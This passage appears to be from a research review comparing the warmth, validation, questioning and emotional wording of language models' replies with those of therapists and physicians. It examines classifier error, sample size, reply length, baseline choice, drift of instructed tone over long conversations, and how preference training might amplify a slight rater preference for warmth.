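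In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025) compared licensed therapists' answers on Counsel Chat, a public forum, with answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama. They gave the models 845 of the forum's questions without further instructions, then scored the sentiment of all the answers. A randomly chosen answer from ChatGPT or Llama would be more positive than a randomly chosen therapist's answer about 83% of the time, and one from Gemini about 70% of the time (our calculation from the reported effect sizes). Gemini's answers were also the closest to the therapists' in length, so length may explain some of the difference in sentiment.

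The researchers asked 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists to rate a sample of the answers, without telling them that models had written some. Both groups rated the models' answers as more encouraging and more respectful than the therapists'. The therapists also tended to find the models' answers more professionally acceptable, although many of the results from this small group would not remain statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. However, forum posts vary in quality and depth, and therapists may write to a stranger in public quite differently from how they talk to a client.

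Recorded counselling sessions come closer to ordinary therapy. For *Alignment of Large Language Model Responses With Human Therapists in Motivational Interviewing*, Teferra, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 154 sessions, containing 3,706 therapist turns, from public videos of demonstrations, role-plays and real counselling. At each therapist turn, they gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, the conversation so far and had it write the therapist's next reply.

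The researchers then examined cases in which the two versions had little in common. The therapists more often clarified a point, asked a direct follow-up question or ended the session. The model often made an empathic statement or reflected the client's words back before moving on. In an invented example, a client says, "I only drink at weekends now." The therapist asks, "How much on a typical Saturday?", while the model says, "It sounds like cutting down has taken real effort, and that matters to you."

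Teferra and colleagues don't report how often this happened, and they looked only at dissimilar pairs, so they were bound to find contrasts. Their prompt also told the model to act as a motivational interviewing therapist and named empathy among the principles, so the result isn't evidence of the model's default tone. The empathic replies weren't necessarily mistakes, either. An automated evaluator gave the model's turns an average of 0.72 out of 1 for suiting the conversation, even though their similarity in meaning to the therapists' turns averaged only 0.29. Teferra and colleagues point out that such replies can fit motivational interviewing well but still slow a session down.

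An older study suggests that extra validation can move a model away from good practice. In *A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists*, Chiu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2 act as therapists, and used a GPT-based classifier to label the behavior in each turn. The classifier labeled 45.5% of GPT-4's turns as "normalizing", which covered validation, empathy and reassurance, compared with 20.5% of the average therapist's. Therapists normalized less in sessions rated high-quality (17.8% of turns) than in those rated low-quality (23.2%).

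The larger Llama 2 model, however, normalized at a rate of 19.3%, about as often as the therapists did. The classifier also made many errors, scoring about 58% on a measure that combines missed and false labels. It is accurate enough to detect GPT-4's large excess, but the difference of about five percentage points between good and poor sessions is less certain.

### Positivity or emotional wording

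Extra warmth in models' replies could mean that they are more positive than therapists' replies, or that they mention feelings of every kind more often. For example, "that must be frightening and lonely" is emotional but not positive. Counting positive and negative words separately can help distinguish the two explanations.

*Towards a Client-Centered Assessment of LLM Therapists by Client Simulation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) tested four models, now old, as therapists for simulated clients. Other language models played the clients, who were based on people in real counselling sessions. The paper used standard word lists to compare the models' language with that of the human therapists. The table gives emotion words as a percentage of all words, so longer replies don't automatically score higher. We calculated the last row.

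| Measure | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 70B | Mixtral | Therapists, high-quality sessions | Therapists, low-quality sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive emotion words | 1.55% | 1.71% | 1.62% | 3.45% | 1.16% | 0.58% |
| Negative emotion words | 0.83% | 0.54% | 0.90% | 0.46% | 0.56% | 0.47% |
| Positive words as a share of both | 65% | 76% | 64% | 88% | 67% | 55% |

All four models used more positive emotion words than the therapists in high-quality sessions, but only Claude and Llama also used more negative ones. Their balance of positive to negative words was almost the same as the good therapists', so their language was more emotional but not proportionally more positive. GPT-3.5 and especially Mixtral did lean toward positive words. The good therapists used twice as many positive emotion words as the poor ones, so a moderate amount of positive language seems compatible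 with good counselling.

These percentages are small, and the prompt asked the models for "affirmations and reflection". Word lists also ignore context, so "You haven't been happy" can count as positive, and a therapist who repeats a client's word "anxious" adds to the negative total.

Counts of specific behaviors in replies give more support to the idea that models are more positive than therapists, at least for praise. In the study by Chiu and colleagues, GPT-4 reflected clients' emotions in 13.8% of its turns, not far above the average therapist's 10.5%. But it reflected their strengths in 39.1% of turns, compared with 9.5% for therapists, and the other three models reflected strengths at least twice as often as therapists. Scholich and colleagues found the same contrast on a smaller scale, with chatbots affirming more than therapists but naming emotions equally often.

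Newer models differ in how often they name feelings the user hasn't mentioned. Notsu and colleagues counted replies that did this, such as telling someone who has described a missed promotion that they feel humiliated (our example). GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each did it in about 20% of replies. Since the overall figure was 32.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro must have done it in more than half of its replies (our calculation). The tendency to talk about feelings therefore depends heavily on the model, apparently more than the tendency to praise does.

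### Fewer questions and more advice

The therapists in Scholich and colleagues' study also read and commented on replies from ChatGPT, Pi and Replika. They often liked the chatbots' validation. One thought a ChatGPT reply that called the client's feelings understandable sounded much like something a therapist would say. Their main complaint was that the chatbots gave advice before learning enough about the client. Most described therapy as "inquiry rather than advice", and one said of the man in the first case, "I have no idea if he met her last week".

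For example, after this man described his girlfriend's reaction, Pi told him, "you deserve to be with someone who respects and supports you". One therapist objected that this might be unfair to the girlfriend, since Pi knew so little about what had happened. The reply is warm, but it takes his side when Pi had heard only his account of the quarrel. Pi could have been equally warm and asked what his girlfriend had said.

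The lack of questions is more serious when a client mentions suicide. Therapists assess the danger by asking whether the person has a plan, the means to carry it out and the intention to do so. The therapists in the study found that the chatbots' replies lacked such questions. Pi's "please don't do that" expresses concern, but it doesn't help establish how urgent the danger is or what would keep the person safe.

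Therapists also become more directive in a crisis, telling the client to go to an emergency department or asking permission to call for help. The chatbots had been directive about the family quarrel but became tentative when the client was suicidal. Only three of the seven gave a specific number to call, and two of those didn't give it until two messages after the client first mentioned suicide. In this case the therapists ranked ChatGPT above the two companion apps, Pi and Replika, although some had found its style robotic, so warmth didn't determine their preference.

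GPT-4 also asked questions less often than therapists did. In the recorded sessions used by Chiu and colleagues, therapists asked about the client's experiences in 44.0% of turns and about emotions in 11.7%, compared with 29.8% and 2.2% for GPT-4. GPT-4 did more problem-solving, in 57.8% of turns compared with 25.9% for therapists. By the standard of motivational interviewing, these differences are in the wrong direction, because therapists in high-quality sessions asked more questions and did less problem-solving than those in low-quality sessions.

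In 2026, Notsu and colleagues found that only 35.2% of model replies contained a question or invitation to reflect, while 84.6% contained suggestions for handling the emotion. They conclude that current models generally favour suggestion over inquiry. However, the models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.7 invited users to explore their experience in about two thirds of its replies, Gemini 2.5 Pro in fewer than one in ten, and GPT-5.5 in roughly a third (our calculation from the overall rate). All three validated users at broadly similar rates, so a model's validation rate is a poor guide to how often it invites reflection.

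Some of the shortfall in questions is a default that users or developers can change with an instruction, although few people in distress would think to give one. When Chiu and colleagues told the models to focus more on asking questions, the share of GPT-4's turns that asked about experiences rose from 29.9% to 57.0%, above the therapists' share in high-quality sessions. GPT-3.5 also asked more, but neither version of Llama 2 did.

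Models' tendency to ask fewer questions may matter as much as their greater warmth, because the two can compound each other. A therapist who has asked about a client's quarrel can affirm something specific, or can discover that there is less to affirm than it seemed. A model that skips the questions has only the client's first account, so its encouragement is more likely to endorse an account that is incomplete or wrong. Notsu and colleagues raise the related concern that when a model tells users why they feel something, they may adopt its explanation instead of working out their own.

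None of these studies tested whether clients do better when a model asks more questions. In the scripted cases, a question couldn't change the next message, so neither therapists nor chatbots could benefit from asking a good one. Some people may also want advice, particularly those who write to a chatbot for practical help.

A study's format can completely hide the value of asking questions. Raters judged the Counsel Chat answers partly on whether they answered the question, and the person who had posted could not reply. "How long has this been going on?" would have scored badly there, even if it was the best thing to say in a session. This may be one reason therapists rated models' answers highly in that study but criticised the chatbots in the study by Scholich and colleagues. Another may be that Scholich's therapists knew they were reading chatbots' replies, although not which chatbots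 had written them.

### Which differences recur

The studies use three main sources of human replies: therapists typing answers to scripted cases, therapists posting on a forum, and counsellors in recorded sessions. The table shows how models' replies differed from those in each source. A dash means no study measured that difference.

| Difference in models' replies | Typed answers to scripted cases | Forum posts | Recorded sessions |
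|---|---|---|---|
| More validation, reassurance or praise | Yes | Yes, as rated by readers | Yes for praise; three of four models for validation |
| More advice | Yes | – | Yes, all four models |
| Fewer questions about experiences | Yes | – | Three of four models |
| More positive wording | – | Yes | Yes, all four models |
| More negative emotion words | – | – | Two of four models |
| More tentative wording | – | Yes | No, less tentative |

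The first three differences appear with more than one source of human replies. Greater warmth appears with all three sources. More positive wording appears with two, though one result is based on overall sentiment and the other on emotion words. The increase in negative emotion words appears in only one study, and only for some models.

The agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than their number suggests. The motivational interviewing comparison and both 2024 studies used the same collection of 259 counselling transcripts, so they largely compare different models with the same therapists. Chiu and colleagues found similar results in a second collection that included other kinds of therapy, but both collections came from public videos, and therapists who know that strangers will watch may follow textbook technique more closely than they do in private.

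The results for tentative language conflict. Wang, Keedy and colleagues found more hedging expressions, such as "possibly" and "it depends", in the models' answers than in the therapists' forum posts. In the client simulation, tentative words made up about 2.5% of the models' language but 4.0% of therapists' language in high-quality sessions. The forum study counted hedges without dividing by length, so the models' longer answers could account for its result. The hedging may also serve different purposes. In a model's answer to a stranger, it may guard against error, while Wang, Xiao and colleagues observed that good therapists use words such as "what" and "if" when helping clients explore difficult feelings.

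## How much of the gap the measurement could produce

Every figure in the two comparisons above could be accurate even if models do not write more caringly than clinicians. A classifier that detects sympathy more easily in polished text would produce a gap between two equally caring groups of writers. Chance in a small sample, a large difference in length, or a set of human texts that were not written to comfort anyone could also produce one. All of these problems occur in the studies, and we can estimate how large a gap most of them could produce.

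### A classifier that misses most disapproval

Barone and colleagues took their emotion labels from a free classifier trained on the GoEmotions Reddit comments. SamLowe, who developed the classifier, compares its labels with human raters' labels in *roberta-base-go_emotions*, using a test set of about 5,400 comments. The classifier assigns a label when the label's score reaches 0.5. Precision is the share of its labels that match the raters', and recall is the share of the raters' labels that it finds. The false-positive rate is the share of comments to which it gives a label when the raters did not. We calculated that rate from the published figures and the size of the test set.

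| Label | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0.61 | 0.30 | 1.3% |
| Caring | 0.45 | 0.32 | 1.0% |
| Disapproval | 0.49 | 0.31 | 1.6% |
| Gratitude | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.3% |

The classifier is excellent at detecting gratitude, which people usually express by writing "thanks", but it misses about seven in ten comments that raters marked as approving, caring or disapproving. Its published accuracy of 95% for disapproval means little. Only about 5% of the test comments carried that label, so a program that never used the label would also be right about 95% of the time.

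The results also depend on the classifier's threshold. If it assigns disapproval at a score of 0.3 instead of 0.5, recall rises to 0.47 and precision falls to 0.41. By our calculation, it then labels 5.6% of the test comments as disapproval instead of 3.1%.

Some of this error comes from the raters who labeled the comments. Demszky and colleagues measured agreement between pairs of raters with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.19 for approval, 0.25 for caring and 0.23 for disapproval, compared with 0.75 for gratitude. The team then dropped every label that only one rater had chosen, so the test comments exclude some of the hardest cases.

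*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that all raters chose the same emotion for only 13.6% of the GoEmotions comments, and that no two raters shared a label for 6.3%. The classifier's recall of 0.31 for disapproval therefore measures how often it matches the vote of one group of raters, and another group might have voted differently.

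Replacing the classifier with a language model wouldn't solve the problem. Inoshita and colleagues asked four models to label 2,000 of the comments. Three of them, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, applied the disapproval label more often than people did, by 16 to 27 percentage points. For approval, the rank correlations between the models' labels and the human ones were only 0.10 to 0.15. The classifier that Barone and colleagues used came closer to the human raters overall than any of the four models, although it had probably seen most of those comments in training.

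### When error hides a gap and when it creates one

A simple formula shows what these errors do to a comparison:

observed share = recall × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

If 10% of physicians' answers and 2% of models' answers really expressed disapproval, a classifier with the recall and false-positive rate in the table would flag about 4.5% and 2.2%. A true gap of eight points would shrink to just over two. When the classifier has the same error rates on both kinds of text, it multiplies the gap by recall minus the false-positive rate, here 0.29.

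Equal error also exaggerates very rare labels and understates common ones, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows for automated content labelling. For disapproval, we calculate that the switch from exaggerating to understating happens at a true share of about 2.3%. With equal error, the real gap would therefore be larger than the reported one, which weakens the sceptic's case.

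The classifier could produce a gap where none exists only if it made different errors on clinicians' and models' text. Suppose that 10% of both groups' answers disapprove, but the classifier detects 31% of the physicians' blunt disapproval and only 10% of the models' tactful disapproval. The measured rates would be 4.5% for physicians and 2.5% for models, although both groups disapproved equally often. The classifier might miss disapproval such as "Please don't do it this weekend" when it follows two sentences of congratulation.

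Caring could have the opposite problem. Demszky and colleagues' own classifier did best on emotions with obvious marker words, and models tend to express sympathy explicitly, in easily recognised phrases such as "I'm so sorry you're going through this". A doctor who writes "Ring me tonight if it gets worse" may care just as much, but the classifier is less likely to detect it.

There is some direct evidence that classifier errors differ between human and model text. In *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?*, Alsadhan (2026) had six models write short tweets expressing particular emotions. Classifiers trained on human text performed poorly on the models' tweets, and vice versa. However, Alsadhan told the models not to name the emotion or use direct synonyms. The human writers had no such restriction, which could account for part of the drop. The emotions tested also did not include approval,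 caring or disapproval. Barone and colleagues describe a similar error, attributing Claude's 82% "very negative" answers to the sentiment classifier scoring cautious wording as negative.

The choice of training data matters too. *Fear Is Not Always Fear* (Öhman and Koufakou, 2026) scored the same 2,765 social media texts with fear classifiers trained on different collections. One classified 71% of the texts as fearful and the one trained on GoEmotions only 8%, although they ranked the texts in nearly the same order. The paper also made 15 comparisons between pairs of collections to see which contained more of an emotion. In eight, the answer depended on the classifier's training data, and in three of those it still did after ranks replaced the scores. The paper didn't study approval, caring or disapproval, but its results suggest that a figure such as "92% caring" is weak evidence of the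 absolute amount of caring, and that even the direction of a difference needs checking with a second classifier.

On iCliniq, the classifier labelled 33% of physicians' answers and 92% of GPT-5's as caring. If 95% of both groups' answers were really caring, the classifier would produce this whole gap by recognising about 35% of the caring answers from physicians and 97% of those from GPT-5 (our calculation). That is possible, since 35% is close to its recall on Reddit. Patients also gave these physicians 4.65 out of 5 for a supportive tone, so most of their answers may well have been caring.

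If fewer physicians wrote caringly, it is much harder to believe that classifier errors explain the gap. If the true share of caring answers were 60% in both groups, the classifier would have to correctly label every caring answer from GPT-5 and also mislabel 80% of its other answers as caring.

### Why published error rates can't correct the results

Epidemiologists have a standard correction for this kind of error, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which reverses the formula above:

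true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

If we apply the Reddit error rates to caring on iCliniq, the physicians' share becomes about 105% and GPT-5's about 295%. Both are impossible, so those rates cannot hold for this study. One reason is that SamLowe's figures describe labels that reached a threshold, while Barone and colleagues counted each answer's dominant emotion, even if its score was low. The worked examples above therefore show how errors affect a gap, but they don't estimate the errors in the study.

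A sound correction needs people to label a sample of the actual replies, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for automated judges. The sample should include enough text from each group to estimate the measurement's error rates separately for each, because these rates can differ between groups. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), an automated judge distinguished right from wrong answers to biology exam questions much better for one model than for another. Correcting both with the same error rates gave a confident result in the wrong direction.

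The correction divides by recall minus the false-positive rate, so it magnifies any mismatch between the groups when that difference is small. The difference for disapproval on Reddit is 0.29, which would magnify the mismatch more than threefold.

Barone and colleagues acknowledge that their general-purpose classifiers may miss nuances of medical language, but they report no hand-labelled sample. The omission is common. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) reviewed communication research and found that scholars largely ignore misclassification. It also found that even a poor classifier can be useful if researchers design the study carefully and correct the classifier's errors.

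### Four answers out of 51

The reported fall in disapproval is too small to establish anything, however good the classifier is. The physicians' rate of 7.8% on MedQuAD is four answers out of 51, and the 5.9% that models rarely exceeded is three out of 51.

Only four physicians' answers were labelled as disapproving, so no model could have shown a statistically significant fall. Because physicians and models answered the same questions, the appropriate test is McNemar's, which uses only the questions on which the two answers received different labels and gives the probability that chance would split them at least as unevenly. If a model's answers never received the disapproval label, all four changes would be in the same direction, and the exact two-sided P value would be 0.125, the chance that four coin tosses all land the same way. A P value below 0.05 would require at least six changes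 in one direction, with none in the other.

Testing more models doesn't help much, since each is compared with the same four answers. We calculate that a study would need about 2,600 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 7.8% to 5.9%. This assumes that disapproval in the physician's answer to a question is unrelated to disapproval in the model's. If the two tend to occur on the same questions, fewer questions would be enough.

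Finding no disapproval labels is also weak evidence that models never disapprove. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated checks on software agents that handle transactions, makes the general point that a near-zero count from a detector with low recall is uninformative about the true rate. We calculate that, at the Reddit error rates, 51 answers would receive no disapproval labels about 9% of the time even if a tenth of them disapproved.

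Chance cannot explain the difference in caring. On MedQuAD, caring was the dominant emotion in four of the physicians' answers and 39 of Mixtral's rewrites. On iCliniq, the figures were about 17 for physicians and 46 for GPT-5. We calculate that the P value for iCliniq would be about one in a million even if the answers were paired in the way least favourable to a real difference. The classifier might still have been detecting something other than caring.

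### Counting per reply or per word

People coded the replies in the study by Scholich and colleagues, so classifier errors don't affect it, but reply length does. The therapists wrote 392.5 words on average across both cases, and the chatbots wrote 1,414.9. We divided the average count for each code by these lengths to get a rate per 1,000 words.

| Code | Therapists, per 1,000 words | Chatbots, per 1,000 words | Higher total count |
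|---|---|---|---|
| Reassurance | 0.5 | 1.1 | Chatbots |
| Affirmation | 2.0 | 1.6 | Chatbots |
| Sympathy | 5.4 | 2.3 | Chatbots |
| Suggestion | 7.6 | 5.2 | Chatbots |
| Teaching | 6.1 | 2.6 | Chatbots |
| Request for elaboration | 16.8 | 2.4 | Therapists |

Per word, therapists affirm slightly more often than the language models, and the difference in sympathy also reverses. Therapists ask for elaboration twice as often as the models in total, and seven times as often per word.

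Only reassurance remains higher for the chatbots, and the evidence for that is weak. If both groups reassured equally often per word, the chatbots would still account for at least 11 of the 15 instances about 21% of the time (our calculation). These rates also come from group averages, even though reply length varied widely among the chatbots.

Whether to count per reply or per word depends on the question. A rate per word describes style, or how much of the writing is praise or sympathy, while a count per reply describes what a person receives. Someone who reads three encouraging remarks receives more encouragement than someone who reads one, even if the three are spread over several pages. If the concern is that repeated encouragement could push someone toward a bad decision, dividing by length could hide the risk.

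For warnings, the most useful measure is usually whether the reply contains one at all. The patient who plans to stop sertraline needs to read "not this weekend" only once, however long the reply is. A rate per word would give a model a lower score for the same warning if its reply also explained how the drug works.

Length is also part of the models' behaviour. Matching replies for length would show whether models use a warmer style, but it would remove a real difference in what people receive. But a count per reply includes sympathy in the last paragraph, which people may never read. One of Scholich's therapists thought a client would get bored with ChatGPT's long answers, and another said a person under high stress would not read all that text.

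### Which humans to compare with

The size of a gap also depends on which human texts researchers choose. Patients rated the tone of the answers in Barone and colleagues' study on both websites, using the same five-point scale. The table shows each model's rating under the base prompt minus the physicians' rating (our subtraction).

| Model | Compared with MedQuAD | Compared with iCliniq |
|---|---|---|
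| Mixtral | +1.4 | −0.4 |
| Med-PaLM 2 | +1.3 | −0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.8 | +0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 0.0 | +0.1 |

Mixtral and Med-PaLM seem much more supportive than physicians when compared with institutional web pages, but less supportive when compared with doctors answering individual patients on iCliniq. The questions also differed, and every model was rated higher on iCliniq. But Mixtral's and Med-PaLM's ratings rose by only about half a point, while the physicians' rose from 2.3 to 4.65.

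A leaflet is a reasonable baseline for someone who would otherwise have looked up a drug's side effects on a health website. Comparing a model with a leaflet can show that the model offers more comfort than the website, but not that it is warmer than a doctor, because whoever wrote the leaflet wasn't trying to comfort a particular patient.

Clinicians who answer forum posts are writing to a real person, but they usually know only what the post contains. In Scholich and colleagues' study, the therapists typed replies to a fictional person, knowing that researchers would examine them. Five or six scripted messages can capture only the start of a relationship, and one therapist observed that an intake session looks very different from therapy a year later.

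Recorded sessions are closer to normal practice, but a transcript leaves out much of what happens in them. Scholich's therapists said they watch a client's nonverbal cues and use them to adjust their approach and ease tension. A therapist can also express concern through a pause or tone of voice, and neither appears in a count of caring words. A model in a text chat can express warmth only in words, so comparing its reply with a transcript will tend to underestimate the therapist's warmth, even if the coding is perfect. Therapists who normally work by text would make a fairer comparison for a chatbot.

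### What survives

The emotion labels provide almost no support for the claim that models disapprove less than physicians. A count of four answers against three would be consistent with a large real difference, no difference or a difference in the opposite direction. To settle this, people would need to read the replies for disagreement and warnings.

The evidence for extra caring is stronger because it comes from more than one instrument. In most of the comparisons that Richter and colleagues reviewed, human raters found the models more empathetic without using an emotion classifier. The length of the replies may have influenced those raters, but it can't explain the higher percentage of positive emotion words that Wang, Xiao and colleagues found in the models' replies.

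The best evidence for the sceptic's view is that Burns and colleagues found compassion ranked similarly in physicians' and chatbots' replies when emotions were ranked by their share of the text. Models therefore often give people more caring statements per reply, but it is unsettled whether caring also makes up a larger share of their text. The gap between 33% and 92% on iCliniq shouldn't be treated as an estimate of any such difference in share.

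Measurement also does not easily explain why models differ so much from one another. Narayan and colleagues applied the same phrase list to Gemini's and GPT-5.4's replies, which were similar in length, and used no human baseline. The large difference they found in empathic phrases therefore almost certainly reflects how the two models write.

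## The case that models are warmer everywhere

If warmth is a general habit of tone, models should also write more positively than people outside medicine and therapy, for example in an essay about self-driving cars or a review of a research paper, where no professional guidance recommends offering comfort. When researchers compared models with people on several tasks like these, the models usually changed the emotional tone, but not always toward the positive. Experiments in which researchers told models to be cold or trained them to be warmer provide better support for a general habit.

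### Writing with nobody to comfort

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) uses 86 essays that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student argued for or against self-driving cars, received comments from a human expert and wrote a second draft. The researchers gave the first drafts and the same comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, so the students' second drafts show how people revised with the same advice.

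Emotional words were then counted using a standard word list. In the models' revisions, positive words were 37% to 54% more frequent than in the first drafts, and words associated with trust were 17% to 53% more frequent. But the models also used 24% to 38% more negative words, so the ratio of positive to negative words could have changed by between a 1% fall and a 24% rise, depending on which figures belong to which model (our calculation). The students' own revisions typically changed each emotion category by less than 5%. The models' revisions were clearly more emotional, and perhaps somewhat more positive.

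Part of the increase may have little to do with emotion. The models used 40% to 60% fewer pronouns and 57% to 90% more adjectives. When a text has fewer small grammatical words, other words make up a larger share of it, so positive and negative words could both become more frequent without any change in attitude.

In at least one essay, Claude Haiku reversed the student's argument when asked only to correct the grammar. The student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. Haiku wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". Abdulhai and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

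Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, used the same collection of essays, along with other student essays and some very short arguments, and found no bias toward positivity. They asked several models to improve each text and looked most closely at the sentiment of the revisions by the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Sentiment fell by more than a fifth in 46% of the texts and rose by more than a fifth in 27%. The average fell from 0.13 to 0.11 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the short German arguments became clearly more positive.

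The two results are compatible. Huber and Niklaus measured the balance of positive and negative sentiment, which barely changes if a revision adds both. The studies also tested different models with different instructions. Together they suggest that a text can gain positive words without becoming more positive overall.

Peer review is a better place to look for missing disapproval, because finding fault is part of a reviewer's job. Abdulhai and colleagues compared two reviews of each of about 9,000 papers submitted to a large machine learning conference in 2026. Detection software had classified one review as written by a person and the other as written by a model. The reviews classified as model-written gave scores about one point higher on average.

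Both reviews concerned the same paper, so differences between papers can't explain the gap, but differences between the reviewers might. The conference banned AI-generated reviews, and a reviewer who submitted one anyway may have read the paper less closely, or chosen a generous score and asked the model to justify it.

When models replied to social media posts or continued them, the emotion mostly shifted toward neutral. In *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) sampled 12,200 tweets and 10,900 Reddit comments about climate change. They had Gemma 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku reply to each post without further instructions and, separately, continue it as if the model had written it. A classifier then labelled the results as joy, surprise, anger, disgust, fear, sadness or neutral.

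When Gemma replied to emotional Reddit comments, more than half of its replies were neutral, whichever emotion the original expressed. Most of the models' texts were less intense than the originals in anger, fear and disgust, and often in joy too. Gemma replied with anger to 21% of the comments labelled as disgust. When it continued Reddit comments in the author's voice, it kept 34% of the angry ones angry but only 10% of the joyful ones joyful, whereas a habit of positivity should have preserved joy more often than anger.

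Xu and colleagues compared the models' replies with the original posts, not with people's replies to those posts. A person replying to an angry post may also be calmer than its writer, so part of the shift toward neutral could come from replying rather than from the model.

A similar tendency appears when people let models write their opinions for them. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. Essays by heavy users of the model were neutral 69% more often than essays by people without access. But participants chose how much to use the model, so the heavy users may have had weaker opinions to begin with.

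One comparison found a clear positive shift, but in only one of three models. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (Dunlap and McCoy, 2026) compared interviews and tweets that models wrote in that dialect with real ones. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average sentence scored 0.135 for people, 0.146 for Gemma, 0.160 for Llama and 0.260 for GPT-4o mini. The models' interviews often described poverty and violence, so cheerful subjects alone are unlikely to explain GPT-4o mini's higher score.

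These studies test the broader idea that models make all writing more positive, and their results conflict. None of them measured approval or caring. Text can also become less negative without becoming warmer, as many of the climate replies did.

### Telling a model to be cold

Another way to look for a habit is to forbid it and see whether it returns. Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) did this with DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*. They prepared 100 conversations, split equally among entertainment, finance, medicine and mental health. Each conversation had 100 user messages, fixed in advance so that every model received the same ones.

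Each model replied to the conversations three times, once with no special instructions, once with instructions to be cynical and sarcastic while still giving some help, and once with instructions to be helpful but distant, without empathy, humanlike emotion or flattery. Another language model scored the resulting 90,000 replies on seven-point scales. Its scores for empathic language agreed closely with those of five human raters on a separate set of replies.

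The instructions worked well at first. In the first third of the conversations, the cold replies scored 2.6 to 3.2 points lower for empathic language than the same model's ordinary replies. The table shows how far each style was from the model's default early and late in the conversation. This distance combines empathic language and humanlike manner for the cold style, and harm, negative emotion and inappropriate communication for the sarcastic style.

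| Model | Cold, early | Cold, late | Sarcastic, early | Sarcastic, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.71 | 1.96 | 2.78 | 1.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.97 | 2.51 | 3.80 | 3.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.61 | 2.12 | 2.84 | 1.12 |

DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini lost more than half of their sarcasm, while Gemini kept nearly all of it. The cold style faded in all three models, but late in the conversation it still kept 72% to 85% of its original distance from the default (our calculation). Reani and colleagues call this "affective default lock-in", but that term is too strong, because users could mostly keep the cold style for 100 turns.

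The default replies also became less warm. According to the fitted trends, the gap between DeepSeek's cold and default replies shrank by 1.15 points over the conversation, but the cold replies warmed by only 0.82. If the cold replies stayed below the default throughout, the default must have fallen by about 0.33. The same calculation gives a fall of about 0.3 for Gemini and 0.2 for GPT-4o mini. These declines account for roughly 30% to 40% of the convergence.

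The results by subject give some support to both a general habit and a response to the setting. Cold replies moved toward the default even in conversations about entertainment, where no caring norm applies. But they moved about twice as far in finance, medicine and mental health (0.62 points compared with 0.29). A habit equally strong everywhere would not obviously produce that difference.

Instructions may also lose influence as a conversation grows longer. A model would then return to its default, whether that was warm, cold or sarcastic. Reani and colleagues didn't tell any model to be warmer than usual. If a model given that instruction cooled over 100 turns, that would suggest models drift back to their default rather than toward warmth.

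### From a slight preference to a strong habit

A model's default tone has to come from training, and could begin to form in pretraining. Marks and Vollberg (2026) point out in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* that positive emotion words are more common than negative ones across many languages. A model that learns to predict such text could pick up the imbalance before any rater sees its replies.

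Marks and Vollberg asked models how they would feel about winning or losing small sums of money, on a scale from −50 to 50. Eight of nine post-trained models rated gains more strongly than equal losses, while people rate the two about equally on the same task. Llama 3.1 405B, a base model that has had only pretraining, showed the same imbalance as those eight, with average fitted ratings of about +41 for winning £5 and −32 for losing it.

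The researchers treat the base model's result as preliminary because it comes from one model and an earlier version of the questions. In the two models they tested further, the imbalance disappeared or reversed when the models rated all the gambling sums together. Rating how it feels to win £5 is also very different from replying kindly to a patient. At most, the result suggests that models may already lean positive before preference training.

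Preference training could then magnify a lean that raters share. Developers often use the raters' choices to train a reward model, a program that gives each reply a score and predicts that raters will prefer the higher-scoring one. In the usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, the prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores:

chance that raters choose A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

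Suppose raters choose the warmer of two otherwise equal replies 55% of the time. The reward model will learn to score the warmer reply about 0.2 higher, because that difference gives a 55% chance in the formula. Raters have to choose one reply even when the difference hardly matters to them, so even a mild preference affects the scores.

The developers next adjust the language model to write replies that score well, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best possible solution changes the odds of a warm reply as follows:

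new odds of a warm reply = old odds × e^(score difference ÷ β)

With β at 0.1, a score difference of 0.2 multiplies the odds by about 7.4. A model that used to write the warm version half the time would now write it 88% of the time. If raters had chosen the warm reply 52% of the time, that figure would be 69%, and at 60% it would be 98%. We calculated these figures from invented preferences. Real training combines several rewards and doesn't quite reach the best possible solution, but a barely noticeable preference among raters could still make a model write warm replies much more often.

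The habit would be general if the reward model added the same 0.2 for warmth in every subject, but the arithmetic doesn't establish that it does. If raters welcome sympathy after a diagnosis but find it tiresome in a reply about broken code, a reward model can learn that distinction, and training would then produce a model that is warm only where people want warmth.

### The GPT-4o update

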